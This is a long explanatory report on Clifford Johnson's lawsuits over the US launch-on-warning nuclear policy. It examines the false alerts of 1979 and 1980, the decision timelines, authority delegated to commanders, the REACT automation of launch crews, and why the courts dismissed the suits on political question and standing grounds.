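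Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, went further and assured Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. The safeguards had caught several, but that could not establish that they would catch every one. Days earlier, Brown had told Carter that the June incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious.

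The same events also support a more worrying reading, that the system kept failing in ways nobody had planned for. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive missile attack. Borning notes that nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system. In 1979 a test scenario caused the false alert. Brown told Carter the same month that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. He may have been right about that particular mistake, but seven months later a chip failed in another part of the system.

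The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, took a middle position in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It judged the failures of November and June preventable and blamed them on procedural errors and software design. It did not consider alarms like the one in March 1980, which began with a real launch, preventable, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind earlier false reports but that false reports had not stopped. Hart and Goldwater had expected false reports to continue, and wrote that the country would have to rely on the judgement of the people running the system.

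It is harder to say how far that judgement can be trusted. The senators noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June, after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Training could not simply push officers towards disbelief, because officers who dismiss false alerts more quickly are also more likely to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

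The alerts of 1979 and 1980 also all came when no military confrontation with the Soviet Union was in progress, so the record does not show what a false alert would lead to during a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials might have been jumpier during a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alert. Borning similarly thought an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a significant risk. He worried about an error during an international crisis, with both sides' forces already on alert and each reacting to the other.

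### A worked estimate of the risk

Johnson had alleged a "substantial probability" of accidental war, but that probability depends on a number he did not have: the chance, *p*, that every check fails during a serious false alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the country is ready to launch on warning and that one such alert occurs each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one accidental launch in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

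If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of nuclear war in a decade is about 1%, and if *p* is 1 in 100, it is about 10%. Many people would call a 10% chance substantial, and some would say the same of 1%. But a court asked to act on either figure would want to know where *p* came from, and nobody had measured it. The assumption of one serious alert a year can be roughly checked. NORAD had three in the seven months from November 1979, and fewer in most documented years.

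No one could have worked out *p* from the checks' perfect record either. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, something that has gone right *n* times in a row could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 3/*n*. If each of the 147 possible-threat conferences counts as a test, *p* could be as high as 2%, so the record does not rule out even the more alarming figure of 1 in 100. If only the four threat assessment conferences count, the record rules out almost nothing.

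Hardly any of the 3,703 routine conferences involved something that looked like an attack, so they did not test whether people could recognise a false one. Counting them all would lower the limit to about 1 in 1,200 and make the system look very safe. But the Pentagon could not use the number of conferences to prove that the system was safe, nor could Brisson use it to prove danger.

One judge at the 1985 hearing said he was inclined to accept at face value that machines make mistakes, but the Ninth Circuit later treated the harm Johnson feared as speculative.

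## Was the launch decision really left to computers?

Johnson's phrase "essentially autonomous" could mean more than one thing. According to the Ninth Circuit transcript, a judge at the 1985 hearing took it to mean that a computer would decide whether to strike and that "no human being will be involved in that decision". A weaker reading is that people would still give the order and turn the keys, but with so little time and information that they could only accept what the computers reported. Defenders of the system replied that people could overrule a false warning, and had done so. Much of the evidence for judging these claims was secret when Johnson sued.

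### The minutes available

A launch on warning had five steps: sensors detected the attack, officers assessed it, the President decided, command posts sent the order, and crews launched the missiles. All five had to happen within the half hour that a Soviet ICBM was in flight. The published timings for these steps come from different years and do not fit together exactly.

RAND's estimate of seven minutes covered everything after the President's decision, including the missiles' climb to high altitude. Satellites could give nearly 30 minutes' warning, so a President who acted on satellite data alone had at most 23 minutes, less whatever time officers spent assessing the data. In the early 1970s, Commander James Martin gave a similar figure of about 20 minutes to a government advisory committee on arms control, according to records the National Security Archive published in 2019. A President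 who waited for the northern radars had about eight minutes. According to the Archive's 2001 collection, Carter would have had three to seven minutes if the 1980 false alert had reached him.

Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft and missile manufacturer, thought a launch would take much longer. They allowed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the launch command, and 11 more for the crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. The crews had once needed only six minutes, but Air Force doctrine had lengthened the time so that nobody would fire before every crew was ready. On those figures, a President who waited for the northern radars would have had no time left. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a leading critic of launch on warning, told the Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that crews needed three minutes at most. His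 figure fits RAND's much better.

| Step | Time | Source of the timing | Who had to act | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellite data within minutes of launch; northern radars after about 15 minutes | Borning | Nobody | Nothing |
| Assessment | Under 6 minutes in November 1979 | Brown | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | Direct sensor data, the radar sites, the international situation |
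| Decision | 3 to 7 minutes | National Security Archive, 2001 | The President | What officers and advisers told him |
| Sending the order | 4 minutes | McDonnell Douglas | Command post officers | Whether the order was authentic |
| Launch | 3 minutes at most, or 11 | Blair; McDonnell Douglas | Missile crews | Whether the order was authentic |

An attack from submarines left far less time. In mid-1981, Pentagon analysts studied a scenario in which such an attack began with American forces already on high alert. The first strikes hit the American command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea. The analysts concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order that quickly.

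### What people could check for themselves

The duty officers were best able to catch a computer's mistake. In 1979 and 1980, they checked with the radar sites and looked at the raw sensor data instead of relying on the false displays, as the Union of Concerned Scientists and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describe.

These checks did not depend on the equipment that had failed, but they still depended on computers, because other computers had already processed the sensor data. Until a warhead exploded, almost all the physical evidence of an attack would reach people through a machine. SAC received satellite data directly, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD, so for half of the evidence on an ICBM attack SAC had to trust NORAD or telephone. Without any computer, officers could still judge the political situation and whether a Soviet attack made sense that day.

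A President would have had less information than the officers. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a review of the Pentagon's organisation, warned that "it is possible that no President could be sure" an attack was in progress unless he already had confirmation of nuclear explosions. He could question the people on the call, but they would be describing the same data.

The missile crews could check whether a launch order was genuine, but not whether the warning behind it was. Before a launch, they must decode the message, authenticate its source, target the missile and unlock it, according to *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert*, an article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

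### What the war plans contained

For years, officials had treated launch on warning as something the country could do but should not plan on. In 1968, SAC's planners called it "the best military answer" to one kind of submarine attack, but also "politically unacceptable". In 1969, Nixon's staff prepared to tell journalists that the idea was "dangerous and irresponsible", partly because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Yet Blair recalls practising it a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. Under President Ford, the Air Force proposed firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning to show that the system worked, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the demonstration.

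Carter's Pentagon studied launch under attack in 1978 and raised an objection close to Johnson's. Its analysts accepted that a credible ability to launch this way might deter the Soviet Union by making a first strike look uncertain, but they did not consider it a viable way to keep the ICBM force effective. The President and his possible successors would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to choose in very little time. The analysts wrote that a President could make the decision to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy ...". Another review, of nuclear targeting, warned against forcing a President to "use or lose" his missiles while he had other options.

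From 1 October 1979, the war plan included a launch-under-attack option that used only Minuteman missiles. Harold Brown had supported such a limited option until SAC persuaded him that the plan's objectives required a larger attack. During the 1980s the option grew to include bombers and submarine missiles.

William Odom objected that autumn in a memo that the National Security Archive later published. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missile silos was under way. He also thought the plan made little military sense, because it targeted some conventional forces and Soviet silos that would already be empty, and could provoke a major Soviet response. If the President ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the American warheads in the second. Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown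 to withdraw the option, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

The false alert of November 1979 came a few weeks later and raised problems for both sides of this argument. It showed how convincing a false attack could look, but the sensors Odom distrusted allowed officers to reject it.

PD-59, Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy, said that launch on warning was not US policy but required planners to prepare options for it. Reagan's equivalent, NSDD-13, stated in 1981 that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also called for leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Neither President ruled out the option in the war plan. In testimony that Borning quotes, Blair told Congress that declared doctrine was a poor guide to what the forces would do, and that they were "operationally geared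 for launch on warning".

Johnson was right that a launch-on-warning capability existed when he sued in February 1984. His definition required only procedures under which such a launch might happen, and the war plan had contained them for more than four years. His word "autonomous" is harder to defend from the same documents. The Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as "execution by National Command Authorities", meaning the President and the Secretary of Defense or their successors, so on paper a person always had to order the launch.

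The 1981 study suggested that the option would probably fail in a real attack, with warheads destroying the command system while officers tried to use it. In a false alert, no warheads would be coming, the communications would work, and an order would reach the crews. The plan could therefore have launched missiles by mistake even if it was likely to fail in a real surprise attack, so the study did not necessarily weaken Johnson's case.

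War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, an article about today's forces, argues that the United States will retaliate against a real attack in any case. Being able to launch early therefore makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. Supporters can accept this and still favour the option because it might deter first strikes, a benefit no one can observe directly.

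### Authority given to commanders in advance

The rule that only the President could order the use of nuclear weapons had secret exceptions. In 1957 Eisenhower issued instructions that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they could not reach him. Kennedy left these instructions in force, Lyndon Johnson approved a similar set in 1964, and the practice continued at least through Carter's presidency. NORAD, then an air defence command, received limited authority in 1965. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told Congress in 1976 that the reason for delegating was concern about responding quickly enough.

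Until October 1968, a plan called Furtherance authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if any attack, even a conventional one, left the President dead or missing, regardless of which country was responsible. The response was automatic in the sense that the decision had already been made, but people would still have had to carry it out.

The government did not officially confirm any of this until 1998. When The New Yorker asked about it in 1985, Donald Latham, an assistant defence secretary, replied, "There are contingency plans. I just really can't discuss them." Clifford Johnson could not have proved in 1984 that such orders existed, and the public still does not know exactly what they allowed at the time.

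Advance delegation lets a general make the President's decision, so it does not show that a computer would make it. It does support Johnson's other complaint, that the President's own judgement might play no part. Borning, writing while the second suit was in progress, said it alleged an unlawful delegation of presidential powers "to subordinates", because the President would have no time to decide. Pentagon analysts had seen the same difficulty in 1978, when they wrote that confidence in launching under attack would require a quick way to transfer authority to a well-briefed survivor if communications with the President failed.

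These commanders may have had to be more cautious than the President. According to Blair, their instructions required them to wait until an attack was confirmed, but not until there was evidence of massive destruction, and SAC called this delayed response "launch under attack". Blair later said that President Clinton quietly rolled back the delegations around 1993. A State Department advisory board reported in 2016 that there was no advance delegation, but said that arrangements for when nobody could reach the political leadership "might be an exception".

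### REACT and the launch crews

In 1989 the Air Force began to automate the other end of the chain, where crews received their orders. Officials put the cost of the programme, called Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT), at $507 million. Neumann's email newsletter, the RISKS Digest (1989), excerpted a trade newspaper's report on it.

Before REACT, the two officers in each launch control centre received war orders over three separate communications channels and authenticated them by hand with secret code books. Under REACT, a computer would sort through the duplicate messages, check the codes and display the result. It would then pass the processed order and any new targets electronically to the equipment that controlled the missiles. "Man will remain in the loop," an Air Force official said. Colonel Michael Mazzaro, one of the programme's managers, said it was "not the stuff of the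 'War Games' scenario", a reference to the film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

Blair expected REACT to reduce human judgement in the launch centres "by some factor", but he thought the effect would be minimal because most of the judgement took place at NORAD or among national leaders. He was probably right about the risk from false warnings, since a crew that copied the codes by hand knew no more about whether an attack was real than a crew that read them on a screen. But REACT removed a step at which two people handled the order themselves. That made the Air Force's assurance less informative, because a person can be "in the loop" while having nothing to decide.

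Johnson called the upgrade "another relentless turn of the hair-trigger screw". He had filed his third suit a few weeks earlier, on 1 May 1989, to challenge this part of the system. He argued that it was reckless to order crews to launch as soon as they received a message with valid codes, because mistaken computer prompts could lead to an accidental launch.

### Which claim does the evidence support?

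Nothing in the declassified documents suggests that a computer could fire American missiles on its own. The war plan required an order from national leaders, and crews had to carry it out. Johnson was wrong if "essentially autonomous" meant that no human took part.

Duty officers could overrule the computers, and did so during the alerts of November 1979 and June 1980. A month before the first of those alerts, a Pentagon officer had set aside written procedure to avoid escalating a doubtful radar report. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) state that officers have correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. Missile crews had no such discretion, because their orders were to confirm that a message was genuine and carry it out.

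It is hard to judge what a President would do, because none has ever had to make this choice. Chambers and colleagues describe a launch as possible but "not prescribed as the default option", and stress that a President can decline or keep gathering information. The Heritage Foundation adds that no one would launch on unclear data, since launching on a false alarm would be much worse than riding out an attack. That reasoning is sensible, but it holds only if a false warning would look unclear.

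People who had worked inside the system were less confident that the President would be free to refuse. Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blair (2014) quotes this to explain why withholding an attack would take far more presidential will than authorising one. Chambers and colleagues provide some indirect support by reporting, as recent progress, that the scripts for these conferences have become "more conversational and less interrogative". This suggests that older scripts pressed the President for an answer.

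Johnson's phrase exaggerated the computers' role in the false alerts on record, which officers caught early and in peacetime. It would be more accurate for a false warning that passed every check. The President would then have heard from people he had good reason to trust that two kinds of sensor agreed, and he would have had eight minutes or less to respond, with no evidence of his own. It would have been hard to tell whether he was making a decision or only approving the computers' conclusion.

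McDonnell Douglas's analysts called the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". Their claim holds only if the errors are independent, and a fault in equipment that handles both sets of data could cause errors in both. Borning also thought the chance very small, but only "under normal circumstances". He expected the United States to activate a launch-on-warning policy only in a crisis, when he most feared an error.

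### The posture in 2026

The United States kept the option to launch on warning after the Cold War. According to Chambers and colleagues, several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Warning data still goes to human analysts, must come from two independent kinds of sensor, and leads to a conference before any decision. Each ICBM now carries one warhead, which makes it a less attractive target, and more of the force is at sea. Chambers and colleagues advised against giving up the ability to launch promptly, because that ability complicates an enemy's plans. They also noted two newer dangers: hackers might insert a false attack into the warning system, and manoeuvring weapons might leave less time to respond.

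The Pentagon is now replacing many parts of the command system, which by some estimates includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The command system's stated purpose is still to support the President's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Kadlec (2026), testifying for the Pentagon before the House Armed Services Committee in April, called the ICBMs both "highly survivable" and the "most responsive leg" of the nuclear force. In the 1980s, the case for launch on warning rested on the view that the ICBMs were vulnerable to attack.

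The policy may be about to change. The Pentagon is conducting what it calls a nuclear strategy review. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes that the Pentagon last updated its guidance on using nuclear weapons in 2024. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, said officials were reviewing that guidance, including the defence secretary's authorities and the responsibilities of the head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor. The aim is to give the White House more options, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

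## How did the government respond, and why did the trial court call it a political question?

In the first suit, the government neither admitted nor denied the facts Johnson alleged. Weinberger's lawyers moved to dismiss the complaint instead of answering it, which let the government stay silent about the policy. An answer would have had to address each allegation, including the one that a launch on warning was "certainly possible". The trial court granted the motion on 18 July 1984, less than five months after Johnson filed.

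John Penrose, an assistant US attorney in San Francisco, defended the dismissal on appeal. According to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals transcript, he told the judges that launch on warning was a political question and did not belong before a court, whether or not it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black people could not be American citizens.

No published opinion seems to contain the trial court's own reasons. The best guide to them is the legal test that both sides accepted and the government's arguments under it.

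### The tests in Baker v. Carr

Judges developed the political question doctrine themselves. In *Atlee v. Laird*, a ruling on the Vietnam War, Adams (1972) acknowledged that the Constitution's clause on judicial power does not explicitly support the doctrine. He traced it to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a President answers for some decisions only to his country and his conscience. In 1849 the Supreme Court refused to decide which of two rival governments of Rhode Island was lawful, partly because the Constitution left that choice to Congress.

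The modern version comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a challenge to unequal voting districts in Tennessee. The Supreme Court held that judges could hear that case and, in explaining why, listed six signs of a political question. Any one of them can be enough. *Anticipating Lamm v. Weinberger II (Romer v. Carlucci)*, a 1988 note in the Creighton Law Review, quotes the list in full. The table paraphrases it and shows how each sign might apply to launch on warning.

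| A court should stay out if | Reason to dismiss Johnson's suit | Reason to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution's text gives the issue to Congress or the President | Together they control the armed forces and foreign policy | Johnson claimed that the executive had taken a power belonging to Congress, and courts often settle such disputes |
| Judges have no legal standard they can find and apply | No rule says how likely an accidental war must be before Congress has lost its power | A court could ask only whether the procedures allowed a war to start without Congress |
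| Judges would first have to make a policy choice that is not theirs | They would have to weigh the risk of accidents against the value of deterrence | The Constitution had already made the choice by giving Congress the power to declare war |
| A ruling would show a lack of respect for the other branches | Judges would be condemning part of the President's war plan | A declaration would order nobody to act, and would protect Congress |
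| The country has an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made | Soviet planners had to believe that the United States might launch on warning | Johnson sued in peacetime, with no military operation under way |
| Conflicting statements from different branches would cause embarrassment | A court would be calling an option unlawful while generals called it essential | Officials had avoided stating any clear policy for a court to contradict |

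Penrose argued only the first two tests before his time ran out. The fifth test may have been stronger than it looks. Reagan's nuclear directive was meant to leave Soviet planners uncertain about the American response, and a ruling that the Constitution forbade launch on warning would have immediately removed some of that uncertainty. Johnson asked only for a declaration, but that would have had the same effect.

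The Supreme Court had also limited the doctrine. In *Baker* it warned against assuming that every case touching foreign relations was one the courts could not decide. Judges were to consider how Congress and the President had handled the particular issue, whether courts were suited to deciding it, and the possible consequences of a ruling. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) the Court added that a judge asked for a declaration should first determine whether the parties have a "live dispute". If they do, a declaration may be available even when no other remedy is. That helped Johnson, who sought only a declaration, but he still had to show a live dispute about a policy the government would not discuss.

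### The hearing of 10 July 1985

Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins heard the appeal in San Francisco. The transcript labels all three "the Court", so it is rarely clear which judge was speaking. Brisson began with the false alerts, but a judge interrupted to say that it would help him decide the case if she talked about *Baker v. Carr*.

She answered by citing the lawsuits over Vietnam, in which plaintiffs had argued that Presidents were fighting a war Congress had never declared. By her account, courts had stayed out because Congress had in effect agreed to the war by passing the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1964 and paying for the fighting. Congress had given no such explicit approval to launch on warning, so judges had no agreement between the branches to defer to. She added that even the courts that stayed out had first examined what Congress had approved, which amounted to a hearing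 on the merits.

The three cases she named supported her less than she suggested. In *Mottola v. Nixon*, a San Francisco trial judge allowed military reservists' challenge to proceed in 1970, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him two years later because the reservists lacked standing. In *Massachusetts v. Laird*, the First Circuit ruled against the state in 1971 because the President had acted with steady support from Congress.

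The third case was *Atlee*, which Brisson told the judges the plaintiffs had won. She may have been thinking of an early ruling in which a single judge refused to dismiss the claims against the Secretary of Defense. But a three-judge court then dismissed the case as a political question. Adams, who wrote for that court, also rejected the idea behind Brisson's argument, that courts could review war powers when the President and Congress were not in conflict. He wrote that this view "has simply never been the law". If he was right, Johnson needed Congress to have opposed launch on warning, not just to have failed to approve it.

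Penrose also argued that Congress had approved the capability, if it existed, by funding it. A judge replied that voting money was not approval. The Vietnam rulings mostly supported Penrose on this point, but members of Congress had known they were paying for a war in Vietnam. The Creighton note describes a stricter rule from environmental law, under which spending bills count as approval only if Congress knew of the precise action and was specifically addressing it. Few members can have known what the secret war plan contained. But in 1981 the Senate had openly voted money for sensors that their backers said would make launching on warning easier.

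Penrose's main argument rested on the first *Baker* test. He said that the Constitution had given military and diplomatic affairs to the President and Congress, and that launch on warning was plainly one of them. A judge objected that only Congress can declare war: "That's not a political question. That's a constitutional issue." Penrose answered that the case did not concern a declaration of war, because Johnson accepted that the President could launch missiles in some circumstances.

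The judge's objection exposed a weakness in the government's position. The Constitution assigns nearly every federal power to some branch, and if that were enough to prevent judicial review, courts could never decide whether one branch had taken another's power. The House of Representatives has the constitutional power to judge its members' qualifications, but in *Powell* the Supreme Court ruled that the House had exceeded that power by excluding an elected member.

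A judge then asked whether federal courts had the power to decide if a President had unconstitutionally taken the country to war. Penrose conceded that they did. He could not rule out a court deciding a case in which a President fought a long war past the time limits in the War Powers Act while Congress resisted. The judge concluded that Penrose must be asking for "some prudential limitation", meaning that the court should choose out of caution not to use its power. Penrose did not dispute this.

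The concession was of little practical use to Johnson. A nuclear war could be over before Congress met, so it would never become the long, contested war that Penrose had described. Johnson's strongest reason for suing early was that a court could rule on launch on warning only before a war began. But this also gave the government one of its best reasons for saying that the courts had nothing to decide, since there was not yet a war to rule on.

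Penrose reached the second test, the lack of a workable standard, only as his time expired, and gave it one sentence. It was probably his better argument. Johnson had alleged a "substantial probability" of accidental war, so a court would have had to set a limit on acceptable risk and then hear evidence, much of it secret, on whether the warning system's risk exceeded it. In 1948 the Supreme Court had said that foreign policy decisions are "delicate, complex, and involve large elements of prophecy", which also describes estimating the chance of accidental nuclear war well.

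One judge said he would expect the technology for responding to be "a powerful deterrent", but added that the subject might be beyond his capability, "which really raises the political question issue". To find that launch on warning made war more likely overall, a court would have had to compare the accidents it might cause with the attacks it might prevent.

The judges had doubts about Johnson's case as well as the government's. One responded to Johnson's complaint about fallibility by saying that every machine, including a car, was fallible. Brisson's uncertain answers about whether the capability already existed were a more serious problem. If launch on warning was, as one judge described it, "what is now only a discussion", Johnson had no live dispute for a court to settle by declaration.

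### An unknown result and a second dismissal

No published decision on the first appeal has been found, so how the three judges ruled is unclear. Johnson's introduction to the transcript, which he posted six weeks after the hearing and appeared alongside messages from Moore and Horning (1985), mentions no decision. Beezer's 1988 opinion in the second suit does not refer to the first.

Johnson evidently did not get his declaration, since he sued again for much the same thing. He may have switched from attacking a "capability" to attacking launch on warning itself because the judges had found his allegations too hypothetical. He might equally have been responding to what they said at the hearing, whatever they later decided.

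According to Beezer's opinion, the trial court also dismissed the second suit as a political question, on 29 April of either 1986 or 1987. The years in the opinion conflict, but federal rules at the time gave a losing party only ten days to ask the court to alter a judgment, so the dismissal and the 17 June refusal to alter it probably came in the same year. Only the court's docket could show which year it was.

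Richard Olderman and Robert Greenspan, two lawyers from the Justice Department's Civil Division in Washington, defended the second dismissal on appeal. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1988 because Johnson lacked standing, and did not decide whether the case raised a political question. By the third suit, the government was relying heavily on standing. Johnson quoted its motion to dismiss in a message to *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (McDonald, Mumaugh and colleagues, 1989). In what he called the key argument, the government's lawyer wrote that an allegation of "high risk" might affect the amount of speculation "but only marginally", and did not turn a feared harm into an actual injury.

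### Other lawsuits over nuclear weapons

Johnson's trial court was not alone in treating such a dispute as a political question. In New York, two members of Congress and women protesting at the Greenham Common base, some of them also suing on behalf of their children, challenged the deployment of the cruise missiles that had prompted Johnson to sue. Judge David Edelstein dismissed the case in 1984. He found no standard by which a court could settle the dispute and thought judges could not determine how the missiles would affect the prospects for peace.

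The Second Circuit upheld Edelstein's ruling in February 1985, five months before Johnson's hearing. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, three judges found no fault with his reasoning but thought two other *Baker* tests applied even more clearly. In their view, the Constitution had given the issue to the political branches, and the court could not grant what the women wanted without first making a policy decision of its own. The judges dismissed the claims by the members of Congress separately, as not yet ripe for decision.

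Johnson's complaint about Congress's power was a more natural subject for a court than the Greenham plaintiffs' objection to where the government had put a weapon. Placing a weapon is an ordinary military decision, whereas Johnson was challenging a way of starting a war. But the weakest part of his suit was a claim it shared with theirs, that a nuclear policy made war more likely. Edelstein had concluded that judges could not assess that kind of claim.

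In December 1987 a federal court in California also dismissed a challenge by two congressmen to the policy of being willing to use nuclear weapons first. According to *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, the court reasoned that Congress might pass a law to solve the problem. The ruling was unpublished and set no precedent, but it shows how hard it was to find a suitable plaintiff, since the court left even members of Congress to seek a remedy from Congress.

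One nuclear suit did get past the political question doctrine. Opponents of putting MX missiles in Minuteman silos argued that the Air Force's environmental impact statement, the study that the National Environmental Policy Act requires, was inadequate. A trial judge in Nebraska dismissed the case as a political question in February 1986, but the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal in May 1988. The Act listed the subjects the statement had to cover, so judges could check the Air Force's work without deciding whether the missiles were a good idea.

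Of Johnson's claims, the environmental one came closest to an argument a court had accepted, but his lawyers left it undeveloped. At most, it could have forced the Pentagon to study the effects of launch on warning, and it would not have led to a ruling that the practice was unconstitutional.

### Would the same ground hold today?

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to apply it, and lower courts called the dispute a political question because it involved the status of Jerusalem. Eight of the nine justices disagreed, holding that the courts had only to decide whether the law was constitutional, which judges routinely do even when the subject is sensitive. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the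 Court named only the first two *Baker* tests, which led some lawyers to think that the other four now mattered less.

That decision could have helped Johnson. He too asked whether the executive had stayed within its constitutional powers, and a judge could no longer refuse to answer merely because the subject was nuclear strategy. But Zivotofsky relied on a specific law that gave him a right, and Congress and the President openly disagreed about that law. Johnson had no such law and could not point to a similar disagreement.

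The government has resisted applying *Zivotofsky* to war powers. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain, sued President Obama over the campaign against Islamic State. He wanted a published legal justification so that he could judge whether the fighting was consistent with his oath to defend the Constitution. In *Smith v Obama Govt Motion to Dismiss*, the Justice Department argued, as Penrose had in 1985, that decisions about using military force belong to the political branches and that courts have no manageable standard for reviewing them. When Smith cited *Zivotofsky*, the department wrote in its *Reply Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Under Rule 12(b)(1)* (2016) that he "dramatically overstates" the decision.

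Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed Smith's case in November 2016, finding that he lacked standing and that his claims raised political questions (*Smith Opinion dismissing case*, 2016). An appeals court later vacated the ruling because Smith had left the army, which made the case moot, so the ruling is not binding. It still shows that a judge could apply the political question doctrine to war powers after *Zivotofsky* much as judges had before.

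Appeals judges in Washington have disagreed about how far the political question doctrine reaches. Silberman, Randolph and Tatel (2000) all agreed that a suit by members of Congress over the air campaign in Yugoslavia should fail, though not for the same reasons. Silberman wrote separately that courts had no manageable standard for deciding whether a President had unlawfully gone to war. Tatel replied that judges could decide whether the country was at war. His view would have helped Johnson, but Johnson's case also required a judge to decide whether a set of procedures made war likely enough to count as a surrender of Congress's power.

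Ten years later the full court considered a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed. In opinions by Griffith, Ginsburg and Kavanaugh (2010), the judges agreed to dismiss the suit but disagreed about whether to rely on the political question doctrine. Griffith, writing for the majority, distinguished between whether a military action was wise, which courts may not decide, and whether the government had legal authority to take it, which they sometimes may. Johnson's claims raised both kinds of question. Whether a President may hand the launch decision to a computer is a question of authority, but whether launch on warning creates too great a risk of accidental war is much closer to a question of wisdom.

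The closest precedent from Johnson's part of the country is against him. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sued in San Francisco in 2014. It argued that the United States had broken its promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2017. It held that American courts could not enforce that part of the treaty without further legislation, and that the claims were political questions in any case. Johnson's claim under the United Nations Charter would probably meet the same obstacle. The ruling would not automatically defeat his constitutional claims, because they were enforceable without legislation and he was not asking judges to supervise negotiations with foreign governments.

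Suits over weapons still face the same barriers, even when a statute seems to apply. American laws restrict arms sales to foreign governments, but Lawfare reports that courts generally decline to hear claims that the government has violated these laws, mostly because of standing or the political question doctrine.

A trial judge in San Francisco would probably still dismiss Johnson's suit, and standing would be the safer ground. If the judge reached the political question, *Zivotofsky* would make it harder to say simply that nuclear policy belongs to the other branches. The lack of a standard would remain a serious problem for any claim that depended on the probability of accidental war. Johnson's claim that a President may not delegate the launch decision to a machine would be harder to dismiss for lack of a standard, because a court could decide it without estimating any probability. However,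 he would have to show that such a delegation had taken place.

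## Why did the appeals court rule on standing instead?

The trial court had dismissed Johnson's second suit as a political question. The three appeals judges, Pregerson, Boochever and Beezer, did not reach that issue because they first decided that Johnson lacked standing. They were following *No Gwen Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge*, a case about military radio towers in which their own court, the Ninth Circuit, had told judges in March 1988 to settle standing first when they face both issues.

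The ruling on standing barred only Johnson, whereas a ruling that launch on warning was a political question would have barred every plaintiff in the circuit from challenging it. In theory, someone with a more personal injury could still have sued, but Beezer's reasons for denying Johnson standing would apply to almost anyone.

### Beezer's reasoning

Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". Judges have based the law of standing on those two words, and some of it was fairly new when Johnson sued. The Supreme Court did not make "injury in fact" the test until 1970, according to a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

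In the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), Beezer started from the usual test of injury, cause and remedy. A plaintiff who needs "speculative inferences" to show the injury, or to connect it to the defendant, has no standing.

Beezer took the rule about speculation from *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), in which poor patients sued the tax authorities for giving charitable status to hospitals that had turned them away. They lost because nobody could say whether the hospitals would have treated them under a different tax rule. Johnson's injury depended on a longer chain of events. The warning system would have to produce a false alert, officers believe it, the President order a launch, and Soviet missiles hit California in reply.

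Beezer did not discuss those links individually. He wrote only that inferences about the "uncertain and indefinite effects" of strategic defence policy were "at best, speculative". He may have doubted whether launch on warning made war more likely, since it might also deter a Soviet attack. Courts do not normally subtract a policy's benefits from the harm it does to a plaintiff, but here the benefit and the harm were both changes in the chance of the same event, a nuclear war. This argument is probably the best defence of the ruling, although Beezer did not make it explicitly.

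Beezer also objected that everyone shared the danger. In his view, Johnson had alleged "only hypothetical injury and a generalized grievance", the latter meaning a complaint that any member of the public could make. Beezer called the injury "pervasively shared" and wrote that such complaints belonged before the elected branches.

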